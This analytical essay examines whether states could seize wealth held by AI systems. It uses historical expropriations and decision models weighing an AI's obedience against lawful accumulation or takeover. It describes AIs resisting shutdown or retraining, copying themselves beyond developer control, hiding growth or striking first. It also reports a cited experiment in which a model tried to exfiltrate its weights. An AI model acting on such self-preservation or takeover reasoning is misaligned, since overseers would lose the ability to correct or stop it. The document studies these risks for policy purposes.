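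At the end of January 1934 the US government raised the official price of gold to $35 an ounce, so people who had surrendered their gold as ordered had received only 59 percent of the new price. Those who had kept theirs held gold with a higher official price, but they could not lawfully own it or openly sell it until the end of 1974. A ban can thus make an asset much less useful even when the state never finds it.

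Like gold kept at home, bitcoin has no bank or issuer that can block it. The owner controls the coins with a *private key*, which is a secret number. To seize the coins, a government has to get the key from a person or a device, or act when the coins reach an exchange, which has customer accounts and obeys court orders as a bank does.

The largest seizure so far became public in October 2025, when American prosecutors announced that they had 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion, and asked a court in Brooklyn to order their forfeiture. They said the coins were the proceeds of fraud by Chen Zhi, the head of a Cambodian conglomerate, who had held the keys himself. They did not explain how the government had obtained the keys, and a Chinese state cybersecurity agency accused the United States of stealing them by hacking a mining business in 2020. It is therefore hard to say whether other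 governments could repeat the seizure by ordinary police work.

A better-documented earlier case is the theft of about 119,750 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex in August 2016. In February 2022 American agents recovered about 94,000 of them, or 79 percent, after they searched a suspect's online storage account under a warrant and decrypted a file of keys. The state recovered a larger share than it had in 1933, but it took five and a half years, and the agents were investigating a single known theft.

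German prosecutors in Kempten seized a convicted fraudster's digital wallet holding more than 1,700 bitcoin, worth over €50 million in early 2021, but he would not give them the password, even after serving his sentence. They said he could not get at the coins either. A court could not imprison an AI, so it could only put pressure on the people around the AI or seize the computers where the key was stored.

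Some governments want to know the holders in advance. Argentina's company bill would allow companies whose members vote with digital tokens but would require those members to register. Ricardo Mihura Estrada, a former president of Bitcoin Argentina, told CNA that he doubted the blockchain world would adopt the scheme, because anonymity is so central there. Registration would still help a state identify holders who do business under its law.

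### Know-how and customer loyalty

A company's customers may be worth more than its buildings, and the state can sometimes transfer their loyalty too. In December 1918 the United States auctioned the American business of Bayer, the German maker of aspirin. Sterling Products bought it for $5.3 million, including the American rights to the Bayer name. Customers' loyalty was attached to that trademark, a legal right that officials could reassign. The German company did not recover full rights to its name there until 1994, when it paid $1 billion for Sterling's American drugstore business.

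Cuba took the Bacardi family's rum distilleries in October 1960 and got the buildings and the local market, but the family already had plants in Mexico and Puerto Rico. Foreign courts let the family's companies abroad keep the trademark. Those companies also had the recipe, experienced staff and their customers outside Cuba, and Bacardi became one of the largest spirits companies in the world.

An AI's reputation could be as valuable to it as Bacardi's was to Bacardi. If thousands of firms rely on the AI's advice, a government can close the company that sells it and ban others from offering it, but cannot transfer the firms' trust to a successor unless they trust the brand more than the system behind it. Know-how is even harder to take away, because a state can acquire a copy of a method without removing it from those who already know it.

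### What a seizure cannot reverse

If an AI earned $100 million and spent $60 million on research, a government that took everything left would recover $40 million and possibly the research equipment. It could not recover the electricity or the researchers' time, and it could not take back the researchers' wages, because the researchers had earned them.

Courts can sometimes order people to return money they received. After Bernard Madoff's investment fraud collapsed in 2008, a court-appointed trustee sued customers who had withdrawn more than they had put in, as well as banks and funds that had dealt with Madoff. The trustee recovered more than $14 billion of the roughly $17.5 billion in principal that customers with approved or pending claims had lost. But the recovery took about fifteen years, and the legal claims depended on Madoff's fraud. Someone who received lawful wages, rent or fees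 from a lawful business would normally keep them.

Political spending can have lasting results as well. California's ban on new wealth taxes would stay in force even if the state later seized the fortunes of the billionaires who backed it. Seizing a donor's fortune would not cancel the favors that a politician or charity felt it owed, though the donor could no longer give more money.

Some of an AI's knowledge is easier to take away than a person's, because it is in files that a company can delete. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete facial recognition models it had trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. A court could similarly order a developer to delete a model that an AI had used its earnings to train. The developer would have to delete every copy, and the order would not affect what employees or other AIs had learned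 from the model.

A state can recover the wealth an owner still holds, but it cannot undo most of what the owner has already done with the rest. Timing therefore matters if seizure is meant as a remedy. An early seizure takes money that the AI could have used to gain influence, while a late one may take only money that it did not need.

### Assets in several countries

Governments can act only on holders within their reach unless other governments help them, and they cooperate best against crime. Since December 2020, most EU countries have had to recognize each other's orders to freeze or confiscate the proceeds of crime. A country has 48 hours to decide on an urgent freezing order and normally 45 days to decide on a confiscation order.

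Cooperation between states to recover wealth can take decades, even when the wealth was stolen. Investigators estimate that Sani Abacha, Nigeria's military ruler, took billions of dollars before he died in 1998. Switzerland returned about $700 million by 2006 and agreed in 2017 to return another $321 million. Nigeria received about $311 million more from Jersey and the United States in 2020. Each country had its own courts and set its own conditions on how Nigeria could spend the money.

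States get less help recovering lawfully held wealth from abroad, because the arrangements for cross-border recovery require a crime. Courts have traditionally refused to collect another country's taxes, and the British House of Lords applied that rule against India in 1955. Tax treaties now provide some exceptions, but they might not cover a special levy on AI-held wealth. A foreign judge might also treat such a levy as expropriation with no effect outside the country that ordered it, as courts did with Cuba's confiscation of Bacardi's trademark.

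Suppose an AI controls $10 billion, with $6 billion in countries that agree to confiscate it and $4 billion elsewhere. Even if those countries seize all $6 billion, the AI keeps 40 percent of its wealth and now knows what their governments intend. Similarly, Russia could still use its yuan and gold after the allies froze its other reserves.

The United States can act more widely than most countries, because banks around the world need access to dollars. The French bank BNP Paribas agreed in 2014 to pay almost $9 billion for moving money through the United States for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. Few foreign banks would risk such a penalty to protect one customer. Smaller countries lack this power, so they would need the United States, or a group such as the G7, to agree that a particular AI's wealth was a danger.

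Other governments may prefer to attract the wealth. A spokesman for Milei's office told CNA that the company bill was meant to make Argentina "an attractive jurisdiction" for automated companies. A country that earns taxes and jobs from AI-run businesses has some reason to refuse another government's request to seize their assets, and the businesses may locate there partly because they expect it to refuse.

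## How far the risk of seizure lowers the value of lawful wealth

A government that can take back an AI's wealth may never do so, or may do so only after the AI has used the money. On the incentive reading, the AI doesn't try to get rich because it expects to lose what it gains. How strongly this deters the AI depends on how likely the loss is and how the AI would fare afterwards. A simple calculation with illustrative numbers can separate these two factors.

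### The value of an income that might stop

Suppose an asset pays a steady income of *c* a year. Its owner discounts the future at a rate *d*, so money next year is worth slightly less to him than money now. Without risk, the asset is worth *c*/*d*, or 20 times the yearly income if *d* is 5 percent.

Now let *h* be the yearly seizure risk and *s* the share of the asset that the state takes. If the asset is worth *V*, the owner needs a return of *dV* a year to be content with holding it. He receives *c* and loses *hsV* on average, so *dV* = *c* − *hsV*, which gives

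*V* = *c*/(*d* + *hs*).

The risk has the same effect as a higher interest rate. If the state takes everything (*s* = 1), a 2 percent risk cuts the value from 20*c* to about 14*c*, and a 20 percent risk cuts it to 4*c*. A rise in risk from zero to 2 percent costs the owner nearly 6*c*, while a rise from 18 to 20 percent costs only about 0.3*c*.

Bond traders face the same problem with borrowers who might default. Duffie (1998), in *Defaultable Term Structure Models with Fractional Recovery of Par*, restates his result with Kenneth Singleton that one can discount a risky bond's payments at the safe interest rate plus the rate of expected loss. *Faustmann Rotation and population dynamics in the presence of a risk* (2013) likewise values forest land by adding the yearly risk of losing the trees to fire or ice to the interest rate.

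People seem to behave roughly as the formula implies. Immordino and Padula, in *Discounting and Expropriation Risk*, used surveys that included people over 50 in eleven European countries, and found that respondents discounted the future more where the risk of expropriation was higher. Estimating *d* from people's impatience and then adding *h* may therefore count some of the risk twice, because their impatience may already include some fear of seizure.

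Compensation reduces the loss. If the state pays a fixed sum *K* when it seizes the asset, the value becomes (*c* + *hK*)/(*d* + *h*). With a payment of 10*c*, an asset at 20 percent risk is worth 12*c* instead of 4*c*, and with a payment of 20*c* the risk does not lower its value. But arbitration tribunals add a country risk premium to the discount rate when they value a seized investment, as Havan (2024) explains in *How to approach expropriation risk as a controversial component of country risk*. An investment that earns $15 million a year forever is worth $150 million when discounted at 10 percent but only $100 million at 15 percent. If the premium covers the risk of expropriation, a state known for seizing property owes less for each seizure.

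Whether the risk of seizure deters investment also depends on what the asset costs. An asset that costs 8*c* to build is worth building at a 2 percent risk, when its value is 14*c*, but not at 20 percent. The highest risk at which it is worth building is 7.5 percent. If the asset costs only 1*c*, the owner recovers the money in about a year, and the limit rises to 95 percent. An AI that could earn money with spare computing capacity would be closer to this second case than to an oil company, so even a very high risk might not discourage it.

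### An AI that needs a fixed sum in ten years

The formula suits an owner who always wants more income. An AI with modest goals might instead need only a fixed sum, for example to pay for a single project, and have no use for more. Suppose it needs the whole sum intact in ten years.

Tarsney measures outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1 in his proofs, and the same scale works here. Completing the project scores 1, and being shut down before completing it scores 0. Plain obedience scores 0.6, either because people will probably give the AI what it needs or because they will give it part of what it needs. A takeover with a 10 percent chance of success scores 0.1.

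The score of the lawful path depends on whether the fortune survives. If the risk is spread evenly over time, the chance that no seizure happens in ten years is *e*^(−10*h*), which is 82 percent at a yearly risk of 2 percent and 14 percent at 20 percent. If a seizure also ends the AI, the lawful path therefore scores 0.82 or 0.14. It beats obedience easily at the lower risk and loses badly at the higher one. The two are equal at a risk of about 5.1 percent a year. (If the state could act only once a year, the scores would be 0.82 and 0.11, and the break-even risk 5.0 percent.)

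At some level of risk, reversibility would restore the cost argument for this AI, but only because of the assumption that losing the money also means losing everything else.

### Losing the gains or ending up worse off

Suppose instead that the state takes the fortune and the AI goes back to obeying, with the same prospects as before. At a 2 percent risk, the lawful path then scores 0.82 × 1 + 0.18 × 0.6 = 0.93. At 20 percent it scores 0.65, still above the 0.6 for obedience. No level of risk makes the lawful path worse than obedience, because the worst outcome leaves the AI where it would have been anyway.

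The results for cases in between depend on what the seizure leaves the AI with:

| AI's score after a seizure | Lawful path at 2% risk | Lawful path at 20% risk | Yearly risk above which obedience is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (shut down) | 0.82 | 0.14 | 5.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 8.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 16.1% |
| 0.6 (same as obedience) | 0.93 | 0.65 | None |

The last row assumes that the attempt takes no effort and arouses no suspicion. At 20 percent risk, the lawful path is better than obedience by only 0.054, so the AI would give it up if effort or suspicion reduced its value by more than that. At 2 percent the margin is 0.33, so these drawbacks would have to be very large to make the attempt a mistake. Reversibility therefore deters an AI only if trying has such drawbacks or if a seizure leaves it worse off than if it had obeyed.

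Research on foreign investors fits this distinction. Akhtaruzzaman, Berg and Hajzler (2017), in *Expropriation Risk and FDI in Developing Countries*, compared 83 developing economies from 1984 on, using ratings of 12 kinds of political risk, such as corruption and weak contract enforcement. A one-standard-deviation fall in expropriation risk went with 72 percent more foreign investment, a much larger effect than any other rating had. They explain this with an old saying about caring more for the return *of* capital than the return *on* it, since bad regulation lowers an investor's profit but expropriation can cost him his whole investment.

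These are ratings of risk, not counts of seizures, and the 72 percent doesn't mean that investors would otherwise have kept their money at home, since many would have gone to a safer country. More importantly, a foreign investor already has capital, which he can keep by not investing. An AI that builds a fortune from its earnings starts with no capital to lose, so the evidence on investors probably overstates how much the same risk would deter it.

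A government worried enough to seize an AI's fortune would probably also want the AI shut down or retrained, so the first row of the table may be the realistic one. But then the shutdown provides most of the deterrence, and taking the money adds little. The deterrent would also require the government or the developer to shut down an AI that had broken no law.

### A more modest AI

An AI with an obedience score of 0.6 has a lot to gain from wealth, but an AI with modest goals would have less. In the earlier example of the objection from lawful wealth, the AI gets 95 percent of what it wants by obeying and 98 percent if it gets rich. If a seizure ends such an AI, the break-even risk of seizure over ten years is only 0.3 percent a year. If a seizure leaves it with 90 percent of what it wants, the break-even risk is 4.7 percent a year. If a seizure leaves it with 95 percent, there is no break-even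 risk, because the AI does no worse than it would by obeying.

The cost argument is therefore right that modesty makes an AI easy to deter, but only with a threat to what it already has. If the threat is only to take back the extra 3 percent, the AI still has some reason to try. At a 20 percent risk, though, the expected gain is 0.004, which all but the smallest cost would outweigh.

### Other assumptions

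The break-even risk depends heavily on how long the AI needs the money. It rises from 5.1 to 17 percent a year if the AI needs the sum for only three years and a seizure would end it, and falls to 1.7 percent over thirty years. Insecure ownership also affects long-term investment on farms. *Hazards of Expropriation* studied villages in northeast China that reallocate land among households, and estimated each plot's risk from how long families had kept their plots. Farmers used less organic fertilizer, which improves the soil for years, on plots they were more likely to lose. But the study also found that guaranteeing their tenure would bring only minimal gains in efficiency, so a measurable effect on behavior can still be small in economic terms.

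A partial seizure does less harm than a total one to an owner who values every dollar. If California voted every two years on a 5 percent levy, and each vote had an even chance of passing, *h* would be 25 percent and *s* 5 percent. The income would then be worth 16*c*, more than under a 2 percent risk of losing everything. But if an AI needs a fixed sum and has exactly that much, even a small levy leaves it short. If it has twice as much and each seizure takes half, it falls short only after two seizures, and the break-even risk rises from 5.1 to about 13.8 percent.

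The risk of seizure may also be greater for larger fortunes. *Resource management under endogenous risk of expropriation* models an owner who stays at risk for longer when the unextracted resource is worth more, and for less time when seizing it is expensive. Akhtaruzzaman and his colleagues add that better institutions can reduce investment when they make an asset more valuable, because the government is more tempted to take it.

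If the risk is 2 percent for an income of *c* and rises in proportion to income, an income of 10*c* carries a 20 percent risk and is worth 40*c*, less than three times as much as the income of *c*. If the risk rises with the square of income, an income of 3*c* carries an 18 percent risk and is worth about 13*c*, so the owner would have been better off with an income of *c*. A risk that rises with income is the best case for the incentive reading, but it limits the size of an AI's fortune more than it discourages the AI from building one. An AI with a fixed target would be affected if the target was large enough to attract attention. If the risk is 0.5 percent for five years and 10 percent for the next five, and the AI is shut down after a seizure, the lawful path scores 0.59, just below obedience.

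Risk aversion makes obedience more attractive if a seizure can ruin the AI. Suppose obedience brings the AI 60 percent of the money it could use, but the AI values money at its square root, so that the first dollars matter most. Obedience then scores 0.77, and the break-even risk halves to about 2.6 percent. But if a seizure only returns the AI to where it began, no amount of risk aversion changes its choice, because no possible outcome is worse than obedience.

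Obedience may also be insecure, since a developer can retrain or replace an AI that does everything it is told. If this happened at a rate of 5 percent a year and ended the AI's chance of completing its project, obedience would score 0.36 instead of 0.6. If wealth gave the AI complete protection against its developer, the break-even seizure risk would rise from 5.1 to 10.1 percent. If wealth gave no protection, the lawful path's score would fall by the same proportion as obedience's, and the break-even risk would stay the same.

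### When takeover is a serious option

In the example so far, a takeover with a 10 percent chance of success is never the best option. If the chance is 70 percent, takeover beats obedience, and only lawful wealth makes it a bad choice. At a 2 percent seizure risk, the lawful path is still best, scoring 0.82 if a seizure ends the AI and 0.93 if it only takes the gains. At 20 percent, those scores fall to 0.14 and 0.65, and takeover becomes the best option. The switch happens at a risk of about 3.6 percent if a seizure ends the AI and about 13.9 percent if it only takes the gains.

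For an AI this powerful, a seizure risk high enough to discourage lawful accumulation makes things worse. The risk would push the AI towards obedience instead only if obedience scored more than 0.7.

### Where the observed rates fall

Estimates of how often states have seized wealth are well below the risks at which the AI in the main example would prefer obedience.

| Yearly risk of losing everything | Where the figure comes from | Value of an income of *c* | Chance of keeping it for ten years |
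|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | Average foreign firm in developing countries, 1960–76, low estimate | 18.9*c* | 97% |
| 0.6% | The same, high estimate | 17.9*c* | 94% |
| 1.3% | By value of foreign investment, 1956–72 | 15.9*c* | 88% |
| 5.1% | Break-even in the example, if seizure ends the AI | 9.9*c* | 60% |
| 20% | Illustrative high risk | 4.0*c* | 14% |

The firm-level figures probably overstate the loss, since they include forced sales and seizures that governments paid for. The 1.3 percent figure covers only property taken without compensation, according to *A Theory of Expropriation and Deviations From Perfect Capital Mobility* (Eaton and Gersovitz, 1982), so *s* is already close to 1 for that figure. At any of these rates, the lawful path is better than obedience in the main example, even if a seizure ends the AI.

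But Eaton and Gersovitz also show why seizures can be rare even when the threat of them is strong. In their simplest model, a government seizes foreign property once the property is worth more to it than the foreign managers who would leave. Investors know this and stop just short of that point, so no seizure happens, but the country gets less investment than it would if its government could not seize anything. An AI whose fortune grew far beyond what companies have dared to build up would face a risk that the historical rate of seizure does not measure.

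The average is also a poor guide to how a government would treat AI-held wealth. For a Russian businessman, the yearly risk of losing the use of his European assets was close to zero until February 2022, and close to 100 percent once he was on the sanctions list. If a state decided that AIs should not hold fortunes, an AI's risk would depend on whether officials could find the money, and could be far above 5 percent.

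Even so, the size of *h* matters less than what happens to the AI after the seizure. If it is no worse off than an obedient AI, the incentive reading fails at every level of risk unless trying itself makes the AI worse off. If a seizure ends the AI, the reading succeeds at an *h* of 5.1 percent for an AI with a good deal to gain and 0.3 percent for a very modest one, and the second figure is no higher than the lowest historical estimate. Past seizures of companies can't show which assumption is right, because a company that loses an oil field usually still has its other business, and no government has yet had to decide what to do with an AI after taking its money.

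## How owners respond to insecure property, and what an AI might do

In the calculations so far, an AI builds up a fortune and then waits to see whether the state takes it, but real owners seldom wait. They have moved their money, paid for campaigns and gone to court, and in Iran an owner's allies helped to overthrow the government that had taken its property. Some of these responses would make an AI more dangerous than its wealth alone would.

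### What owners did, and what an AI could do

| Response | Example | Could an AI do it? | Would it be seeking power over people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving | Billionaires who left California | Yes, if it can run on computers elsewhere | Yes, if it escapes its developer's control |
| Hiding assets | The Delaware trust linked to Kerimov | Yes, through nominees or private keys | Not in itself |
| Buying political protection | The campaign against California's wealth tax | Yes, through a person or company | Yes, though often lawfully |
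| Showing loyalty | Russian businessmen's payments for the war | Yes | No, unless it is a pretense |
| Suing | ConocoPhillips, the Yukos shareholders | Only if the nominal owner sues | No |
| Calling on a stronger power | Anglo-Iranian and the 1953 coup | Perhaps, through a rival state or other AIs | Yes |

A billionaire who moves to Texas to avoid a tax is still subject to American law, but an AI that copies itself to a computer its developer doesn't control has escaped shutdown and retraining as well as the tax. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, had information that Anthropic meant to retrain it. In one setting, when it had the opportunity, the model tried to copy out its weights (the numbers that make up the model) in 35 to 80 percent of cases, compared with 0.5 percent when it lacked that information. The model was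 protecting its values and had no money, so the experiment is weak evidence about wealth. But it suggests that some AI systems already respond to a threat by trying to leave.

Campaign spending, like the more than $333 million raised against California's tax, is lawful. An AI that paid for such a campaign would still gain influence over the rules that people live under, even if it only wanted to keep its savings. The risk of seizure can therefore give an AI with modest goals a reason to want power that its goals alone would not give it.

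A developer would struggle to tell whether an AI's apparent loyalty comes from shared aims or from fear of shutdown. Sekatskaya argues that coercion works only while the designers know more than the AI and are physically stronger, and she doubts they can keep these advantages permanently.

Suing threatens the public least, and an owner with access to fair courts has less need of a private army or a friendly foreign power.

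### Why a promise not to seize is hard to believe

A government could try to prevent the more dangerous responses by promising to leave lawful wealth alone, but if it is strong enough to take everything, it can also break that promise. This is the *commitment problem*, which the political scientist James Fearon made one of his main explanations of war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Because war is destructive, both sides would usually prefer some division of the disputed property to fighting. They may still fight if one side is growing stronger and cannot bind itself to keep the bargain later.

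Suppose humans and an AI divide 100 units a year for two years. If they fight in the first year, humans have an 80 percent chance of winning. The winner takes everything in both years, and each side loses 10 units in the war. Fighting is worth an expected 150 units to the humans and 30 to the AI. If they instead split each year's units, with 80 going to the humans and 20 to the AI, they would get 160 and 40 in total, which is better for both.

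By the second year, however, the AI has grown and would have a 70 percent chance of winning a war. It can expect 60 from fighting, so it will no longer accept 20, and the humans can get at most 40. Even if the AI gave them all 100 in the first year, they would end up with 140, less than the 150 they expect from attacking immediately. The humans therefore have a reason to attack even though the AI has done nothing to provoke them. If the AI foresees this, it has a reason to hide its growth or strike first.

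*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) studies the same problem between states. It examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not trample them if powerful AI gave it a decisive advantage. A convincing promise seems hard to make if the adversaries are very confident that the United States would gain that advantage and use it. If they have doubts, which the paper describes as more realistic, a limited reassurance may be enough to stop them from starting a preventive war. By analogy, an imperfect guarantee of its property might be enough for an AI if it made waiting better than acting.

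The usual example of a state that solved the problem is England after the revolution of 1688. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that lenders had good reason to distrust the Stuart kings, one of whom stopped paying his bankers in 1672. After 1688 Parliament controlled taxation, and from 1701 the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, because people were now willing to lend. The promise to repay was believable because Parliament represented many of the lenders and had just replaced a king.

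Other economic historians doubt that 1688 changed so much. Gregory Clark found in 1996 that returns on land and other private investments hardly moved, which suggests that private property was already secure. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in 2006 that the government's borrowing costs stayed high for decades. But if North and Weingast are right, the lenders were safe because they had political power. An AI that became secure in the same way would have power over the government, either directly or through human allies. According to the cost argument, an AI with modest goals would not seek such power.

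A very strong AI would have the same difficulty making promises to people. Thompson's *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) extends his earlier model to an AI that no government can punish. He suggests that the AI might bind itself to a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, because people will produce more for it to tax if they expect to keep some of their output. He identifies nothing that would stop the AI from changing its mind later except its own interest in future output.

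### Salib and Goldstein's game

Salib and Goldstein propose property rights for AIs as an answer to the commitment problem. They begin with a world without such rights, in which humans and an AI can each attack or ignore the other. An attack by humans includes shutting down, retraining or taking total control of the AI, while an attack by the AI means permanently disempowering humans.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
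|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

If the humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If the humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for the humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Threatening the AI with legal penalties doesn't help, because it already expects the humans to shut it down.

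The game is about AIs of moderate power, which are hard to control but would risk a great deal in a war. It also assumes that a successful surprise attack is worth more to the AI than peace. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) does not assume this. In its game, humans choose whether to trust the AI or preempt it, and the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. If confrontation would leave the AI worse off than peace, trust and cooperation can be a stable outcome, but otherwise the only equilibrium is conflict. Confrontation would often leave an AI with modest goals worse off, because peace already gives it most of what it wants. The risk of seizure makes peace worth less to the AI, which moves it closer to conflict.

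Salib and Goldstein first consider a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. When humans exploit the AI and it obeys, this right might raise the AI's payoff to 1,500 and leave the humans with 3,500. The AI would then obey, since rebelling would bring it only 1,000. But if a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such right would work, because the AI would need at least 1,000 to prefer obedience, and that would leave the humans with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. The humans would also always have a reason to withdraw the right, because everything it gives the AI comes at their expense.

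Trade, by contrast, can benefit both sides. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. In the model, a trade is worth 3 to each side if courts enforce the contract and 1 if they don't. Courts can enforce a contract for one vaccine, but they can't enforce a promise never to attack, because no court would be left after a successful attack. After 1,667 enforced trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could get from a surprise attack.

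Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that adding it would in general only require more trades. But a discounted series of payments has a maximum total value. If each trade is worth 0.06 percent less than the one before, the whole series is worth 3/0.0006, or exactly 5,000, and with any higher discount no number of trades is enough. That limit is about 20 percent a year if the two sides trade every day, and about 0.7 percent a year if they trade once a month. As in the previous section, the chance that a government will seize the AI's earnings counts towards the AI's discount. The exact limits depend on invented payoffs, but a government that keeps the option of seizure always makes peaceful trade less attractive to the AI.

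Even if AIs have rights, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, since each side still does best to attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, as a sign of good intentions. They also admit that their solution fails if humans have nothing left to sell. An AI that is mainly short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because people don't need those chips to live, but an AI that is mainly short of energy would be competing with people for it.

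### Whether AIs would respect a shared system of property

Assadi (2026), in *The case for AI property rights*, asks why the other 49 American states don't take Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion. They could amend the constitution and would easily win a war. He thinks they hold back mainly because taking it would make every other owner fear being next, and people would stop investing. AIs that owned property within the same legal system would have the same reason not to rob humans, even if the humans were helpless and the AIs didn't want their labor.

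Assadi also expects property rights to improve the AIs themselves. A company that could no longer keep its AI's earnings would have to train an AI that wanted to repay the cost of its training, so the company would have a commercial reason to give the AI goals that fit the company's own.

He names three ways AIs could do without the existing system. One AI might become so dominant that it needed nobody else's cooperation. A group of AIs might coordinate so well that they no longer needed property rules. Or AIs might agree on rules that protected only AIs. He thinks the first is unlikely, because he gives only a 5 to 10 percent chance to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves its own software. If AIs enter the economy gradually, he expects them to come to depend on its rules.

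Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, consider the third possibility natural. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they point out that nobody who sees a man take eggs from his hens concludes that he steals from people. AIs could likewise respect each other's property and ignore ours. They might be able to inspect each other's minds for honesty, or together build a new AI that they both trusted, and humans would not be skilled enough to take part safely. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice. They cannot say when or how the arrangement would end, but they are confident that the humans would take charge.

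Assadi doubts that AIs will coordinate so well, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves and one party could hide a back door in an AI that several had built together. He adds that a man selling ice cream on a beach is safe from Amazon, although Amazon is far better organized. But police whom Amazon doesn't control also protect the ice cream seller.

The history of seizures gives each side some support. Governments have often taken property from one kind of owner without much frightening the rest. Japan took most of its largest fortunes in 1946 and 1947, and Euroclear's holdings have grown since the EU froze Russia's reserves. If states can single out foreign oil companies or the very rich, AIs could probably single out humans. Russia's seizures better support Assadi's warning, because they spread from an opponent of Putin to businessmen who had been loyal to him. But the fear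 this caused has not stopped the state from taking more.

A more general objection is that property is only a record that someone with power enforces. A family keeps its house because the police will remove an intruder, and if AIs ran the police, the land register would protect the family only as long as the AIs chose to follow it. The same objection applies to a government that wants to take an AI's wealth, because a confiscation order is also only a record until somebody carries it out.

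### When the state depends on the AI

The remedy reading assumes that a government could still act once the AI's wealth had become dangerous. By then the country might depend on the AI for its output, its tax revenue or the running of its government.

An oil company usually loses bargaining power once it has built the wells, because the government can run them without it. An AI that manages power grids or designs drugs does ongoing work that the state cannot take over by seizing a building. Its bargaining position is more like that of the companies whose tankers Iran needed in 1951, and that position may strengthen every year.

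Suppose a government discovers that an AI's businesses are dangerous. It estimates that each year of waiting adds one percentage point to the risk of a disaster that would cost ten years of national output, so a year's delay has an expected cost of 10 percent of a year's output. Seizing the businesses would cost half of what they produce in a year. If they make up 1 percent of the economy, a seizure costs 0.5 percent of output and is clearly worthwhile. If they make up 40 percent, it costs 20 percent, and a government that looks only a year ahead will wait. The next year it will probably depend on them more. It could avoid this by acting early, before it had much evidence of danger, but that would be the kind of preventive attack Fearon describes, and the AI could anticipate it.

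Tax revenue gives the government another reason to wait. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a ruler with a lasting stake in his subjects' output will tax them instead of robbing them. In Thompson's paper the ruler is a superintelligent AI, but the reasoning also fits a government that could seize an AI's wealth. Let *S* be what the government gets by taking everything now, *s* what it can collect in each later year after doing so, *T* what it could collect every year in tax, and *δ* the value it puts today on one unit of next year's money. It prefers to tax if

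*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If *S* is 100, *s* is 5 and *T* is 30, the government taxes rather than seizes as long as *δ* is at least 0.74. Few governments value next year's money at less than three-quarters of this year's. The AI's wealth would then be fairly safe even if the AI had no legal rights, but the government would be just as reluctant to seize it to protect the public.

The government might also need AI to carry out the seizure. Freezes on Russian assets worked because banks and registries matched names and blocked accounts. If AI systems did that work, the state would depend on them to act against another AI. That could still work, since human police arrest other humans, and AIs from different developers may have different aims. It would be much less reliable if the systems were copies of the targeted AI or had reasons to cooperate with it.

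Salib and Goldstein suggest that people should keep some way of harming AIs' interests. Even an off switch that worked only some of the time would make an attack riskier for an AI, and so would the ability to cripple production of advanced chips, which AIs need more than people do. These measures might deter an AI from attacking, but they would not recover its money or replace the work the country relied on.

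### Seizure as a reason to resist

The previous section found that a seizure deters an AI from accumulating wealth mainly if it leaves the AI worse off than obedience would have. But a harsher seizure also gives an AI that is already rich more reason to resist. On that section's scale, shutdown scores 0, obedience 0.6 and a completed project 1. If the seizure ends in shutdown, even a 10 percent chance of winning makes resistance worthwhile, because that chance is worth 0.1. If the seizure only returns the AI to obedience, and failed resistance means shutdown, the AI needs a better than 60 percent chance of winning for resistance to be worthwhile.

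Secure rights would reduce the AI's reason to fight, but they would also make it harder for people to respond to misbehavior by withdrawing those rights. Salib and Goldstein consider the worry that granting rights might be irreversible, because AIs would become part of everyday life and people could no longer agree to withdraw their rights. They reply that if some AIs did something frightening, people would probably unite against them and override the rights. If so, the rights would be less secure than they looked. A well-behaved AI would keep its property only until some other AI misbehaved, and it might prefer to act before that happened.

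A government could reduce the conflict by saying in advance what it would take and why. Salib and Goldstein would make an AI's property conditional on duties, such as not investing in weapons or political influence and not improving its own abilities without human oversight. AIs would also have to disclose how they use their computing power. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs rights to privacy or to copy themselves. Penalties for breaking these rules would have to be larger than the immediate harm, because an AI slowly gaining power might not have hurt anyone yet.

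If the penalty for breaking these rules took an AI's gains but left it running, the AI would have little reason to fight, but also little reason not to get rich. The arrangement would still depend on courts that the AI expected to be fair and that the government could not overrule. North and Weingast argue that English lenders got that assurance through their influence in Parliament. Salib and Goldstein note that without political rights an AI could lose its wealth to very heavy taxes. But they add that in the United States non-citizens cannot vote in many elections and foreign companies operating abroad have no free speech rights, yet few governments tax either group so heavily. They make no strong prediction about whether AIs should have political rights.
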